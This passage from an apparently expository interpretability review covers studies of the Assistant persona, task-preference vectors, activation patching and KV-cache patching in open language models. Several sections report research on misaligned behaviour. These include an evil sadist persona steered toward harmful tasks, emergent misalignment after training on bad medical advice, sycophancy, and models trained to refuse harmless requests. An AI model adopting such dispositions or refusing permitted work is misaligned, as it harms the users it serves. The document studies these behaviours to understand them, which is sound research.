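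Some of the processing that determines who will speak may happen during the user's turn, at least in Gemma, which complicates the idea that the persona is inactive while the model reads. Steering certain layer-9 features made the Assistant step in and comment on a role, even after the character had replied, but only when the steering covered at least part of the user's next message.

The Assistant may also serve as a point of reference for other characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles as 22 characters, then asked it, in each character, whether it had written a given summary. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries as its own 97% of the time, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's only 30% of the time.

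For the characters least like the Assistant, a good predictor of these claims was the difference in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token:

advantage = entropy when reading as the Assistant − entropy when reading as the character

A pirate tends to claim a text that is more predictable to the pirate than to the Assistant. G. replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 characters, and the Assistant remained among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. This is correlational evidence from one model. The two entropies come from separate runs, so the model may not calculate what the Assistant would have written during the pirate run.

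### Whether an answer depends on the axis

These directions also exist in base models, which shows that post-training reuses representations learned in pretraining. A particular answer still may not depend on them. Moving the model along the axis, like adding a user's suggestion, might shift the logits too little to change the chosen answer.

Steering can't settle where the Assistant persona is represented, because the intervention may be larger than any change that occurs naturally or may activate a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues warned. A direction that affects choices also need not be specific to one persona. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues trained on the Assistant steered the choices of other personas too.

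Capping comes closer to a test of dependence because it only limits activations to a normal range. The fall in harmful replies suggests that many of them depended on the model's distance from the Assistant. The steady benchmark scores are weaker evidence, because the model is probably already close to the Assistant on an ordinary maths problem, and capping would then change little whether or not the answer depended on the axis. A steady average can also hide individual changes, as it did with Poonia and Jain's good and bad students.

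Ablation tests more directly whether a behaviour depends on a direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports such a test in Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning had made it broadly misaligned. Removing the model's own direction for the misaligned persona reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. About half of the misaligned behaviour in this model therefore depended on that direction, and the rest must have had another source.

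An ablation that changed nothing would be harder to interpret. When Danilov and colleagues ablated single features in a preliminary check, the behaviour known to be linked to each feature rarely changed, probably because other features carried the same information. They therefore used steering, so their results show what the Assistant's features can do during role-play, but not whether a character's replies depend on them.

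Kauvar's preschooler persona would make a good test case in an open model. Researchers could ask for the square root of 27 with and without the preschool prompt, then swap only the two runs' positions along the Assistant Axis, and repeat the swap along a random direction as a control. If the preschooler then answered 3√3 after the Assistant Axis swap, its ignorance would depend on its distance from the Assistant. If it still said "I don't know", its ignorance would probably depend on more specific features, such as those for a child speaking.

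## Choosing which of two tasks to do

When a user lets a chatbot choose between two tasks, its choice depends on the tasks and on which character the model is playing. The Assistant Axis can't explain the choice by itself, because two characters can be equally far from the Assistant and still like very different tasks. Gilg and colleagues looked for a direction that represents how much the character likes a task, and followed its effect through Gemma-3-27B from the words of the tasks to the start of the reply. A character can have a reason to prefer one task to another but has none to prefer heads to tails, although preferences can affect coin flips too.

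### Turning choices into utilities

Gilg and colleagues list two tasks in a prompt and tell the model to choose one and do it. In the prompt quoted in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post about the same project, the model must begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". They took their 6,000 tasks from real chatbot conversations, lists of simple instructions, mathematics competitions, harmful requests and requests that bring two values into conflict.

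These tasks form almost 18 million pairs, far too many to test. To rank all the tasks from a small share of the pairs, Gilg and colleagues adapted a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, then gave every outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers.

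Models don't always choose the same way twice, so each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a short story has a mean utility of 1.0 and a maths problem has 0.7, each with a variance of 0.18. The difference in means is 0.3. Dividing it by √(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.6 gives z = 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the model should choose the story about 69% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the recorded choices.

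A ranking like this makes sense only if preferences rarely run in a circle, with x beating y, y beating z, and z beating x. Mazeika and colleagues found such circles in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models. The scale has no natural zero, so a negative utility means only that the task ranks fairly low, not that the model dislikes it.

To ask fewer questions, the method repeatedly chooses the pairs that should be most informative, which are tasks with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. In the earlier post, with about 15 comparisons per task, the utilities from three repeat runs correlated with the original ones at 0.94. Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

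### Fitting the probe

To train the probe, the researchers gave Gemma one task at a time, with no alternative, and recorded the residual stream x at the end-of-turn token. They then used ridge regression, which looks for the weights w and constant b that make this total as small as possible:

sum over tasks of (utility − (w·x + b))² + α × |w|²

The first part measures the prediction errors, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, the probe could fit any set of utilities perfectly, because x contains 5,376 numbers and Gilg and colleagues trained on only 4,000 tasks. They used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and kept the last 1,000 for testing. At layer 32, the correlation between predicted and real utilities on the test tasks was 0.825. The researchers call the direction w the preference vector.

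Recording one task at a time also answers an objection from a commenter on the earlier post, that the probe might detect which text is likely to appear in the reply rather than how much the model favours a task. Han and colleagues found this problem with probes inside a chain of thought. When the prompt contains a single task, the reply will normally be about that task whether its utility is high or low, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting what comes next.

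### How much the wording of a task gives away

A probe can predict Gemma's preferences without detecting anything like a preference inside the model. Gemma tends to choose maths problems, so a probe that only recognised maths would do fairly well. The correlation between predicted and measured preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2, where the network has done very little processing.

Gilg and colleagues checked the probe in two ways. First, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 of them and tested it on the remaining one. A probe that had learned only "maths is good, harmful requests are bad" would have little basis for predicting preferences on a new topic. Second, they trained the same kind of probe on vectors that a separate text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, produces to summarise texts. The encoder has no part in Gemma's choices. The probe on Gemma's activations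 predicted Gemma's preferences better than the probe on the encoder's vectors did, and by a wider margin on held-out topics. The researchers found the same with Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated several well-known probing studies with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. It averaged the vectors over each text, which discards word order. Probes on these averages still distinguished twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. So when a probe decodes a property from a model's activations, we can conclude little until we know how well the property can be decoded from the text alone.

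The encoder is a strong baseline because its training may have taught it something about which texts people find appealing or objectionable. At the end of the user's message, it separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the preference vector did. It fell short only when the researchers changed the preference but not the task.

### Changing the preference and keeping the task

One set of prompts described Gemma as loving or hating a subject such as cheese, then offered it a different kind of task about that subject, such as a maths problem about cheese. Gemma's new dislike of cheese counted against the task, while its usual preference for maths counted in favour. On these tasks, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with changes in how often Gemma chose the task. With prompts that stated both preferences and made them conflict ("You love math; you find cheese tedious"),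 the correlation was 0.88.

A finer test changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. The task about that interest ranked first among 50 tasks by the probe's score in 36 of 40 comparisons, and in 26 of 28 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

A probe that responded only to the task would not have produced these results. But the tests don't completely rule out a descriptive explanation, as Gilg and colleagues acknowledge. The network might represent that the speaker in this text likes cheese, as it would for a character in a novel, without that representation affecting the choice. To test whether it did, the researchers had to change the activations.

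### Steering at the words of the tasks

Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. At layer 23, Gemma was 94 percentage points more likely to choose a task when they added the vector at its words than when they subtracted it there. Steering only one of the two tasks moved the choice by about 50 points. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector at one task had much more effect than adding it.

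Across the 20 layers tested, the effect rose sharply at layer 17, peaked at layer 23, faded after layer 26 and had collapsed above layer 35. The researchers chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and then used 150 other pairs, but some tasks appeared in both sets. They also extended the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so they call that range exploratory. A stricter procedure might change the exact size of the 94-point effect, but it would be very unlikely to eliminate it.

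In the earlier post, steering moved choices by only about 17 points on pairs where the model had no firm preference. The steering vector came from layer 31, where the probe worked best. If the researcher also applied it at that layer, it was after most of the window. In that case, choosing the steering layer by the probe's accuracy would have led to the wrong conclusion about how much this direction matters.

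Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Activation along the "blissful" direction, measured in the middle layers at the words for an activity, correlated with the activity's Elo rating at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction correlated at −0.74. When they steered the model with 35 emotion directions, those with the strongest correlations generally moved the ratings most (r = 0.85). This is useful support because the researchers derived the directions from stories about emotions rather than from the model's choices.

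Steering leaves some doubt about what the vector represents, because adding it to a task's words might make that task more prominent in the context rather than more attractive. Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out.

### Patching the end-of-turn token

The end-of-turn token sits between the tasks and the model's reply. Gilg and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the choice passes through this token. They ran the model on the same two tasks in the opposite order, then copied the activations at the end-of-turn token and the line break after it into the run on the original prompt. Patching the line break alone had no effect.

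Patching the last token of a prompt at a late layer always succeeds, but a few tokens follow the end-of-turn token, including the marker that opens the model's turn. A choice held at the end-of-turn token can affect the reply only if attention heads copy it to later tokens. Patching the end-of-turn token after the heads have copied the choice should therefore fail.

Gilg and colleagues patched one layer at a time, using 932 prompts per layer. Patches up to layer 24 changed almost no choices. The share of choices that changed rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from 28 to 34, and dropped to almost zero at layer 35. The choice is apparently present at the end-of-turn token by about layer 28 and has moved to later tokens by layer 35.

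At layer 32, steering the words of the tasks has little effect, but the end-of-turn token still affects the choice. A probe at this token can still predict preferences well past layer 35, where editing the token's vector no longer changes anything, so a probe alone would not have shown at which layers the token affects the choice.

The researchers also patched the token at every layer at once. They tested all 4,950 pairs of 100 tasks, in both orders, and patching flipped the choice in 56.9% of the 9,611 prompts that gave usable results. We can't use this figure to judge whether patching every layer works better than patching one, because the two experiments used different samples.

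### A place in the list or a particular task

The end-of-turn token might hold the chosen task's letter, its place in the list or its identity. To find out which, Gilg and colleagues patched all layers again on 200 of the prompts, this time also changing what the recipient prompt contained.

| Recipient prompt | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Same tasks as the donor, in the opposite order | 84% |
| Same, but with the labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 75% |
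| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

The first figure is much higher than 56.9%, so the 200 prompts must have been easier overall, and the rates are useful only when compared with one another. In the second row, new labels make little difference, so the token does not mainly hold a letter. In the third row, the recipient does not contain the donor's preferred task, so a flip can only mean something like "choose whatever is in second place".

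Gilg and colleagues conclude that the token encodes both a position and a task's identity. They attribute the 31% to the position and the other 53 points to the task's identity, which can affect the choice only if that task is one of the options.

The swapped order makes this division doubtful. Suppose Gemma chooses a story over a maths problem in either order, and the recipient lists the story first while the donor lists it second. If the donor's end-of-turn token holds "the second task", the patched model will switch to the maths problem, which counts as a flip. If the token holds "the story", the model will still choose the story. For a pair like this, every flip is therefore evidence that the token holds the chosen task's place rather than its identity.

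Copying the chosen task's identity can flip the choice only when the order of the tasks decides it. For instance, if Gemma always takes the first task, it chooses the story in the recipient and the maths problem in the donor. Copying "the maths problem" would then flip the choice, but copying "the first task" would not. To measure the two components, we would need separate flip rates for pairs where Gemma has a stable preference and pairs where its choice depends on order.

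The drop from 84% to 31% could have other causes. The stored position may be tied to the content of the original tasks, so that later heads can't use it properly with new ones. The tokens after the end of the turn may also take information directly from the new tasks that favours one of them. The safest conclusion is that the token carries the position of the chosen task, in a form that still works when the labels change. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that, in smaller models, a probe at the end of a list of options could identify the position of the winning option before its letter was available.

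### One vector under seven characters

To find characters with different tastes, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of 15 prompted personas, grouped the similar ones and kept a varied selection. Besides the Assistant, the final set had a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and a sadist named Damien Kross, the evil persona from the earlier experiments. Each message described the character before presenting the tasks. The personas chose as expected. The slacker's favourite tasks included saying whether sharks are mammals, and the mathematician's least favourite included writing a scene for a romantic comedy.

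For each of the seven characters, the researchers measured a new set of utilities and trained a new probe. They then tested each probe on the other six characters, for a total of 42 combinations. They compared each result with the correlation between the two characters' utilities, which is how well we would do by assuming that the second character shares the first one's tastes. The probes did better in all 42 combinations, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

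Much of the variation that a correlation of 0.44 leaves unexplained comes from the character used in training. In the 30 combinations without the Assistant, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the character it was supposed to predict. Training on four characters instead of one, with the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71. We would expect this if the characters share some representation of preference, and a probe trained on one character mixes it with that character's particular tastes.

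After the researchers accounted for the preferences of the two characters involved, the remaining pattern in the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. This result provides no evidence that the Assistant's preferences persist underneath every other character's, although Danilov and colleagues found that some of the Assistant's other features stay active during role-play.

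The clearest change of sign came from about 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewrite. Gilg and colleagues applied the Assistant's probe at the end of a reply already written into the model's turn. The harmful version's score minus the harmless version's score was −4.52 for the Assistant and +1.15 under the evil persona. A probe on the text encoder did not show this reversal. The reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at that position. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank but kept its sign.

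The preference vector also scored true claims higher than false ones for the Assistant, by 1.9 standard deviations. A prompt describing a compulsive liar reversed the difference, to −1.84. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a factuality probe. Probes for preference and for truth may both partly detect whether a statement suits the current speaker.

Steering gives stronger evidence that the characters share a direction, because it tests whether each character's choices respond to it. Steering with the vector trained on the Assistant almost completely controlled the choices of every prompted character. Under the evil persona, the chance of picking a given task ranged from 5.9% to 94.1%, depending on which way the model was steered.

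The evil persona chose the harmless task whenever the researchers used the vector to push that task up. If the vector only made the model obey its persona prompt more closely, positive steering would always have moved this persona toward the more harmful task. The effect was also nearly as large when the persona was described in an earlier turn of the conversation. On open questions with no tasks to choose between, though, the vector did strengthen the character. Another model's ratings of how evil the replies were rose from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil persona, while ratings of the Assistant's replies stayed at the bottom of the scale. The vector evidently has no fixed content such as cruelty or kindness, and its effect depends on which persona is speaking.

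The choice between the same two tasks therefore depends on the persona, but the personas share at least part of the computation that leads from preference to choice. Most likely, the persona affects how the network values each task, and a shared computation turns those values into a choice. Patching activations between personas at the words describing the tasks could confirm this.

### Characters trained into the weights

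All these characters came from prompts. Fine-tuning can instead build a character into the weights, and the results for fine-tuned characters conflict. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, poetic, loving and so on. The probe predicted each version's preferences better than the chat model's own preferences did. This included a misaligned version whose preferences correlated with the chat model's at −0.14 and with the probe's predictions at 0.25. These figures use the best layer for each character, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it is.

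They also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, but the probes barely transferred between the sadist and the Assistant. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the Assistant's. Each probe predicted its own character's preferences well, scoring 0.71 for the sadist and 0.94 for the Assistant.

Perhaps fine-tuning on cruelty gave the model a new way of representing its preferences, whereas a prompt would only have changed how it used the existing one. Sturgeon and colleagues suggested something similar about emergent misalignment and beliefs. But the sadist was also made from a different model than the prompted characters. Gilg and colleagues point out that a smaller network may have to represent several characters' preferences in the same space, while a larger one has room to represent them separately. Fine-tuning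 Gemma into a sadist would help distinguish the two explanations.

### When steering and removal have no effect

Steering also failed in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe was accurate, with a correlation of 0.946, but pushes of the usual strength along its direction moved choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Qwen's mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

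The choice of layers may be just as important. This small pilot used ten pairs of tasks and tested six layers, at 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90% of the network's depth. Gemma's window, from layer 17 to layer 26 of 62, runs from 27 to 42%, so a window at a similar depth in Qwen would fall between the first two layers tested. Pushes up to 40 times stronger moved choices by 5 to 17 points, with no steady increase as the pushes grew, but the researchers tried these only at 79% of the depth, where steering does almost nothing in Gemma either. The failure is therefore weak evidence that Qwen lacks a direction of this kind.

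Gilg and colleagues also deleted the direction from Gemma's residual stream at every token, and 98 to 99% of the choices stayed the same. This held even at layer 23, where steering has its greatest effect. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75 and 97% the same. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many other directions, and that a random deletion disturbs some of them. They add that deleting any one direction out of 5,376 may remove too little to change many choices.

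Other directions also carry information about preferences. When the researchers removed the vector from the recorded activations and trained a second probe on what was left, it predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but its accuracy fell sharply on new topics. The second probe's direction also tracked preferences under other personas nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first.

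The preference vector is therefore sufficient to change Gemma's choices but not necessary for them, like one of two attention heads that produce the same answer letter. Its role in ordinary choices may be smaller than this suggests, because the steering may have been stronger than any natural change.

### Before assistant training

The base version of Gemma seems at first to contain some of the chat model's preferences. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, probes on the base model's activations predicted the chat model's utilities on held-out topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for probes on the chat model itself. A small text encoder reached only 0.35, which made 0.63 look high.

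A reader objected that this encoder, with 22 million parameters, was far too weak for a fair comparison. The author then tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which nearly matched the base model and did well and badly on much the same topics. So the base model's score may reflect little more than a good summary of what each task is about.

The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 is also hard to interpret. Post-training may have given the chat model its preferences about harmful requests, security, maths and coding, since the chat model was furthest ahead on these subjects and developers concentrate on them in post-training. But the researcher recorded the two models at different points. The chat model was recorded at the marker that opens its turn, and the base model at the last word of the task, because a base model has not learned to use such markers. The author accepts that post-training may simply teach the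 network to gather information about the whole request at the boundary between turns, which could also explain the gap.

The post considers two ways a base model could contain such a signal. It may already represent what the current character values, whoever that is, as we would expect from the persona selection model. Or it may have complex descriptive features that happen to match the chat model's preferences, and post-training may connect them to choices. Probes can't separate these possibilities, because they differ in whether the features have any effect.

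Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested for such an effect at several stages of training. Valence here means how positive or negative a state is. A model first wrote short passages about two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, without any steering. The researchers then ran the same text through the model again, adding a positive or negative direction to its activations only during the turns about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The visible words were identical in every condition, so any change in the choice had to come from the activations stored at those earlier turns.

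In five of the seven models tested, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Random directions had much smaller effects. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, possibly because Berg and Kaiser steered it too late, at layer 31. Gilg and colleagues found that a preference must reach the words of a task by about layer 26 to have much effect on the choice. They used a different direction and task, but steering at layer 23 might well have worked here too.

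The effect was about as large when the steered passages described someone other than the model visiting the zone. The steering seems to have marked the zone itself as good or bad, and whoever chose next could use that mark. This fits the finding that one direction controls the choices of several characters in Gemma.

Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B. The effect was almost absent in the base model, small after supervised fine-tuning, and appeared mainly during preference training. In the smaller Olmo model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, the ability to match an answer to its letter came from pre-training. The link between a positive internal state and a choice seems to come much later, at least in this family of models. But the base model may have responded less to a direct request to choose, which would weaken the measured effect even if part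 of the link already existed.

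## Exchanging activations between a base model and its post-trained version

Testing checkpoints separately can show when a behaviour appears in training, as it did for Berg and Kaiser's Olmo models, but not which parts of the network changed to produce it. Cross-checkpoint patching can help locate the change. In this method, researchers give both checkpoints the same text and copy activations from one into the other. Because only the weights differ, any effect of the patch comes from training.

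The exchange is possible because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a direction in layer 10 of the tuned model should still represent roughly what it did in the base model. Researchers need to check this. Most of these experiments use plain text because a base model has not learned the chat template, but a chat model may behave less like the Assistant without its usual markers.

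### An early result in the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied the method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using 80 prompts that each had one reply people had preferred and one they had rejected. Chaudhury replaced one model's activations with the other's, one layer at a time, and measured how much more log-probability the patched model gave to the preferred reply than to the rejected one. Activations from the tuned model made the base model favour the preferred replies more, mainly when patched into the middle layers. Patching the base model's activations into the tuned model changed little. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized in a few middle layers.

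The small effect of the late layers is puzzling. If each patch replaced the whole residual stream, as the description suggests, patching the last layer should give almost exactly the tuned model's result. A small effect there and a large one in the middle would mean that models patched at the middle layers favoured the preferred replies more strongly than the tuned model does. The middle peak would then be partly a product of mixing two models.

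The supporting analysis is also weak. Chaudhury tried to predict the size of the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only the distance at layer 8 had any predictive value, and its coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger distance there went with a smaller gain. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as preference-trained in some places and as supervised fine-tuned in others. The paper is useful as an example of the method, but I would not rely on it to show where alignment is located in the model.

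### Four combinations of early and late layers

Inserting the tuned model's entire residual stream into the base model at some layer is the same as running the tuned model's early layers and then the base model's late ones. The early and late layers can each come from either model, so there are four possible combinations. The table gives invented results for two imaginary post-trained models. The score is the logit of the tuned model's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's preferred token.

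| Early layers | Late layers | Score, first imaginary model | Score, second imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −2 | −2 |
| Base | Tuned | −1 | 1 |
| Tuned | Base | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 4 | 3 |

In the first model, switching to the tuned late layers adds 4 when the early layers are also tuned (from 0 to 4), but only 1 when they come from the base model (from −2 to −1). The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

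interaction = effect of tuned late layers after tuned early layers − effect of tuned late layers after base early layers

For the first model it is 4 − 1 = 3. For the second it is 3 − 3 = 0.

Post-training might produce the first pattern by training the early layers to mark a text as a question for the Assistant, and the late layers to favour a reply whenever that mark is present. The base model's early layers wouldn't produce the mark, so the post-trained late layers would have little to respond to. A researcher who exchanged late layers only within the tuned model would find an effect of 4, and could easily conclude that the late layers alone produce it.

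### Late changes that need earlier ones

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) ran this comparison on seven models that other developers had trained from Llama-3.1-8B, counting layers 19 to 31 as late. Using 1,400 prompts, Zhou had the base model and each post-trained model continue the same text until they first preferred different tokens, and measured the score at that point.

| Model trained from Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction, in logits |
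|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (trained on mathematics) | −0.54 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu after preference training | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | 2.20 |

In most of the general assistants, the effect of the late layers' changes depends heavily on the changes to the early layers. OpenMath2 is an exception, though its late layers changed enough to matter. On mathematics prompts, they added 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after OpenMath2's own. A large late change can therefore work almost independently of the early ones.

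The same was true of the released chat versions of five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits after base early layers and 2.44 after tuned ones, so they had less than a third of their normal effect on the base model's activations. They raised the tuned model's preferred token to first place in 22% of cases after base early layers and in 51% after tuned ones. The complete tuned model always ranks this token first, so it must already have been first in roughly half the cases when only the early layers were tuned.

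The seven models differ in their data, methods and length of training, so we can't tell from the table why their interactions differ. To isolate one factor, Zhou trained two versions of the same base model to give identical replies in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed order. One version learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "::DAX::". Training on codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and raised it in all six pairs of training runs.

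Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already represent a familiar instruction in a usable way, while a new code has no meaning until training gives it one. If so, two models could learn to express the same character in different ways, depending on whether their training data described the character in ordinary words or gave it an arbitrary label. Nobody has tested this with characters, and the size of the interaction is unpredictable even in Zhou's experiment. It was negative in all three Llama runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes.

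A positive interaction could also arise simply because tuned late layers do badly when the activations from base early layers are in a slightly unfamiliar format. Zhou tested the simplest version of this explanation by rotating one model's activations to match the other's, and the average interaction barely changed (1.609 before and 1.615 after). OpenMath2 also shows that a mismatch is not inevitable. More complicated mismatches remain possible in the other models.

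### Knowing that Bokaro is not in China

Post-training could change an answer by changing what the network represents about a text or by changing how it uses that representation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tried to separate these two effects in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main measure was d′, which is 0 when a model doesn't distinguish two classes, rises as it distinguishes them better, and is negative when it tends to order them backwards.

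In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 2.66 on newspaper articles, but the d′ of the models' own answers was mostly near zero or negative. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the difference between the texts was easy to detect from their wording.

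In another task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true ones perfectly in every base model, scoring the maximum d′ of 4.54 on this test. But the answers of two base models scored much lower, at 0.80 for OLMo 2 7B and −0.88 for Apertus 1.5 8B. After supervised fine-tuning, their answers scored 3.36 and 4.54. A probe trained on statements without negation ranked the negated ones backwards in both base models, as though it detected only whether the city and country belonged together. This suggests why the base models' answers scored so low.

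To locate the repair, Laubrock patched the residual stream at different parts of the prompt. By layer 16 of 32, patching in the tuned model's activations at the tokens after the statement was enough to repair both base models. Patching at the statement itself had no effect in Apertus and a partial effect in OLMo 2. The results from this layer alone would suggest that post-training mainly changes how the network uses a statement it already represents well.

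Results at other layers complicated that conclusion. In OLMo 2, patching the tuned model's layer 12 activations into the base model at the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair. Fine-tuning had changed the representation, and the base model's own later layers could already use the improved version. In Apertus, the same patch transferred at most 23%. In Gemma 3 12B, patching the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% of the repair at a third of the network's depth. This result is less certain because the base version rarely answered with either permitted word.

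As in other sweeps, patching the later tokens also transfers any information already carried there from the statement, so the result doesn't show which computation produced the difference. Representation and use are different, but this makes them hard to distinguish with a single patch.

Laubrock also tested whether training data could determine how a model uses what it represents. Adding 1,994 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data raised OLMo 2's d′ on other newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18. The same training lowered its d′ on students' chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because features that marked AI writing in the news indicated human writing in the chats. Probe results at the words of the texts hardly changed. The model's individual answers about the chats also correlated with the output of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model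 (rank correlation 0.68). Fine-tuning seems to have connected the model's answers to a signal that was already in the base model.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested whether a model doing addition uses the carries that a probe detects in its activations. Probes found the carries about equally well in OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning and after the last stage of training. But when the researcher patched in activations from a sum with the opposite carry in 64 tests, the model never gave the complete answer that the patch should have produced. Exchanging the written reasoning had a clearer effect. Reasoning from the final version improved the answers of all three post-trained checkpoints, so the main gain seems to come from what the final version writes rather than how it uses that reasoning.

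### Hybrids that fall outside both parents

Laubrock's hybrids often scored outside the range between the two original models, whereas a hybrid that simply inherited part of the effect of training should score within it. The table gives results for Apertus on telling textbook summaries written by people from those written by an AI.

| Early layers | Remaining layers | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
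| All base | All base | 0.43 |
| All fine-tuned | All fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| First 8 base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| First 1 fine-tuned | Base | 0.73 |

The hybrid in the fourth row did much worse than the fine-tuned model, so mixing the models must itself have lowered the score. The whole drop therefore can't be attributed to harm that fine-tuning did in the first eight layers. The last row is even odder, since the hybrid with one layer from the worse model got the best score. Six of the 18 Apertus hybrids and four of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably above or below both parents.

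As a control, Laubrock had the same hybrids judge ordinary factual statements, a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. Only one of 28 hybrids was reliably outside the range, so mixing the models evidently doesn't damage all their judgments. However, the models were already good at this task, and a small disturbance can reorder answers much more easily when a model is close to guessing. Laubrock acknowledges that a better control would be a task on which the models score near chance and which fine-tuning hadn't affected.

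These results are a reason to be cautious when interpreting any single hybrid. A checkpoint's early layers may be enough to change the answer when placed in the other model, even if the change normally happens in other layers. Reporting both original models' results alongside each hybrid's at least shows when a hybrid does something that neither original model does.

### A behaviour stored at the prompt

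When a model writes a reply, its attention heads use a key and a value stored for every earlier position, so they don't have to process the prompt again for each new token. The key helps determine how strongly a head attends to that position, and the value helps determine what information it carries over. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged these keys and values between models, so that one model processed the prompt and another wrote the reply.

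They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each for 12 separate tasks. Their "base" models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns further training of an existing assistant. Most of the trained habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, transferred well when the original model used the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values. Misalignment also transferred considerably. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers on its own, but did so 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's keys and values for both the prompt and the reply.

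Unlike habits, the skills of extracting records and converting Hungarian spelling into pronunciation mostly did not transfer to the original model. The fine-tuned models also kept much of these skills when they used the original model's stored activations for the prompt. This suggests that the skills depend on the weights in use while the model writes. A habit the original model can already carry out may need only the right signal from the prompt, just as a system prompt can make the model speak German without any training.

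A few positions, mainly in the system prompt and the chat template, had most of the influence on the next-token probabilities. The last token of the prompt was especially important for misalignment and sycophancy. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may have made it easy for fine-tuning to store a general disposition there. Loos and Eberle also cite work in which a misaligned model behaved well again after its stored activations for everything before the user's question were replaced with the original model's.

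If a trained character works this way, the network has begun to represent it before the first word of the reply. But the result may depend on how lightly the model was trained. Loos and Eberle mostly used low-rank adaptation, which learns a small addition to the weights. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models relied less on the stored keys and values. In a task that converted sentences into structured commands, when the fine-tuned models used the original model's keys and values throughout, 17 to 41% of their replies collapsed into repetition.

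### Copying weights instead of activations

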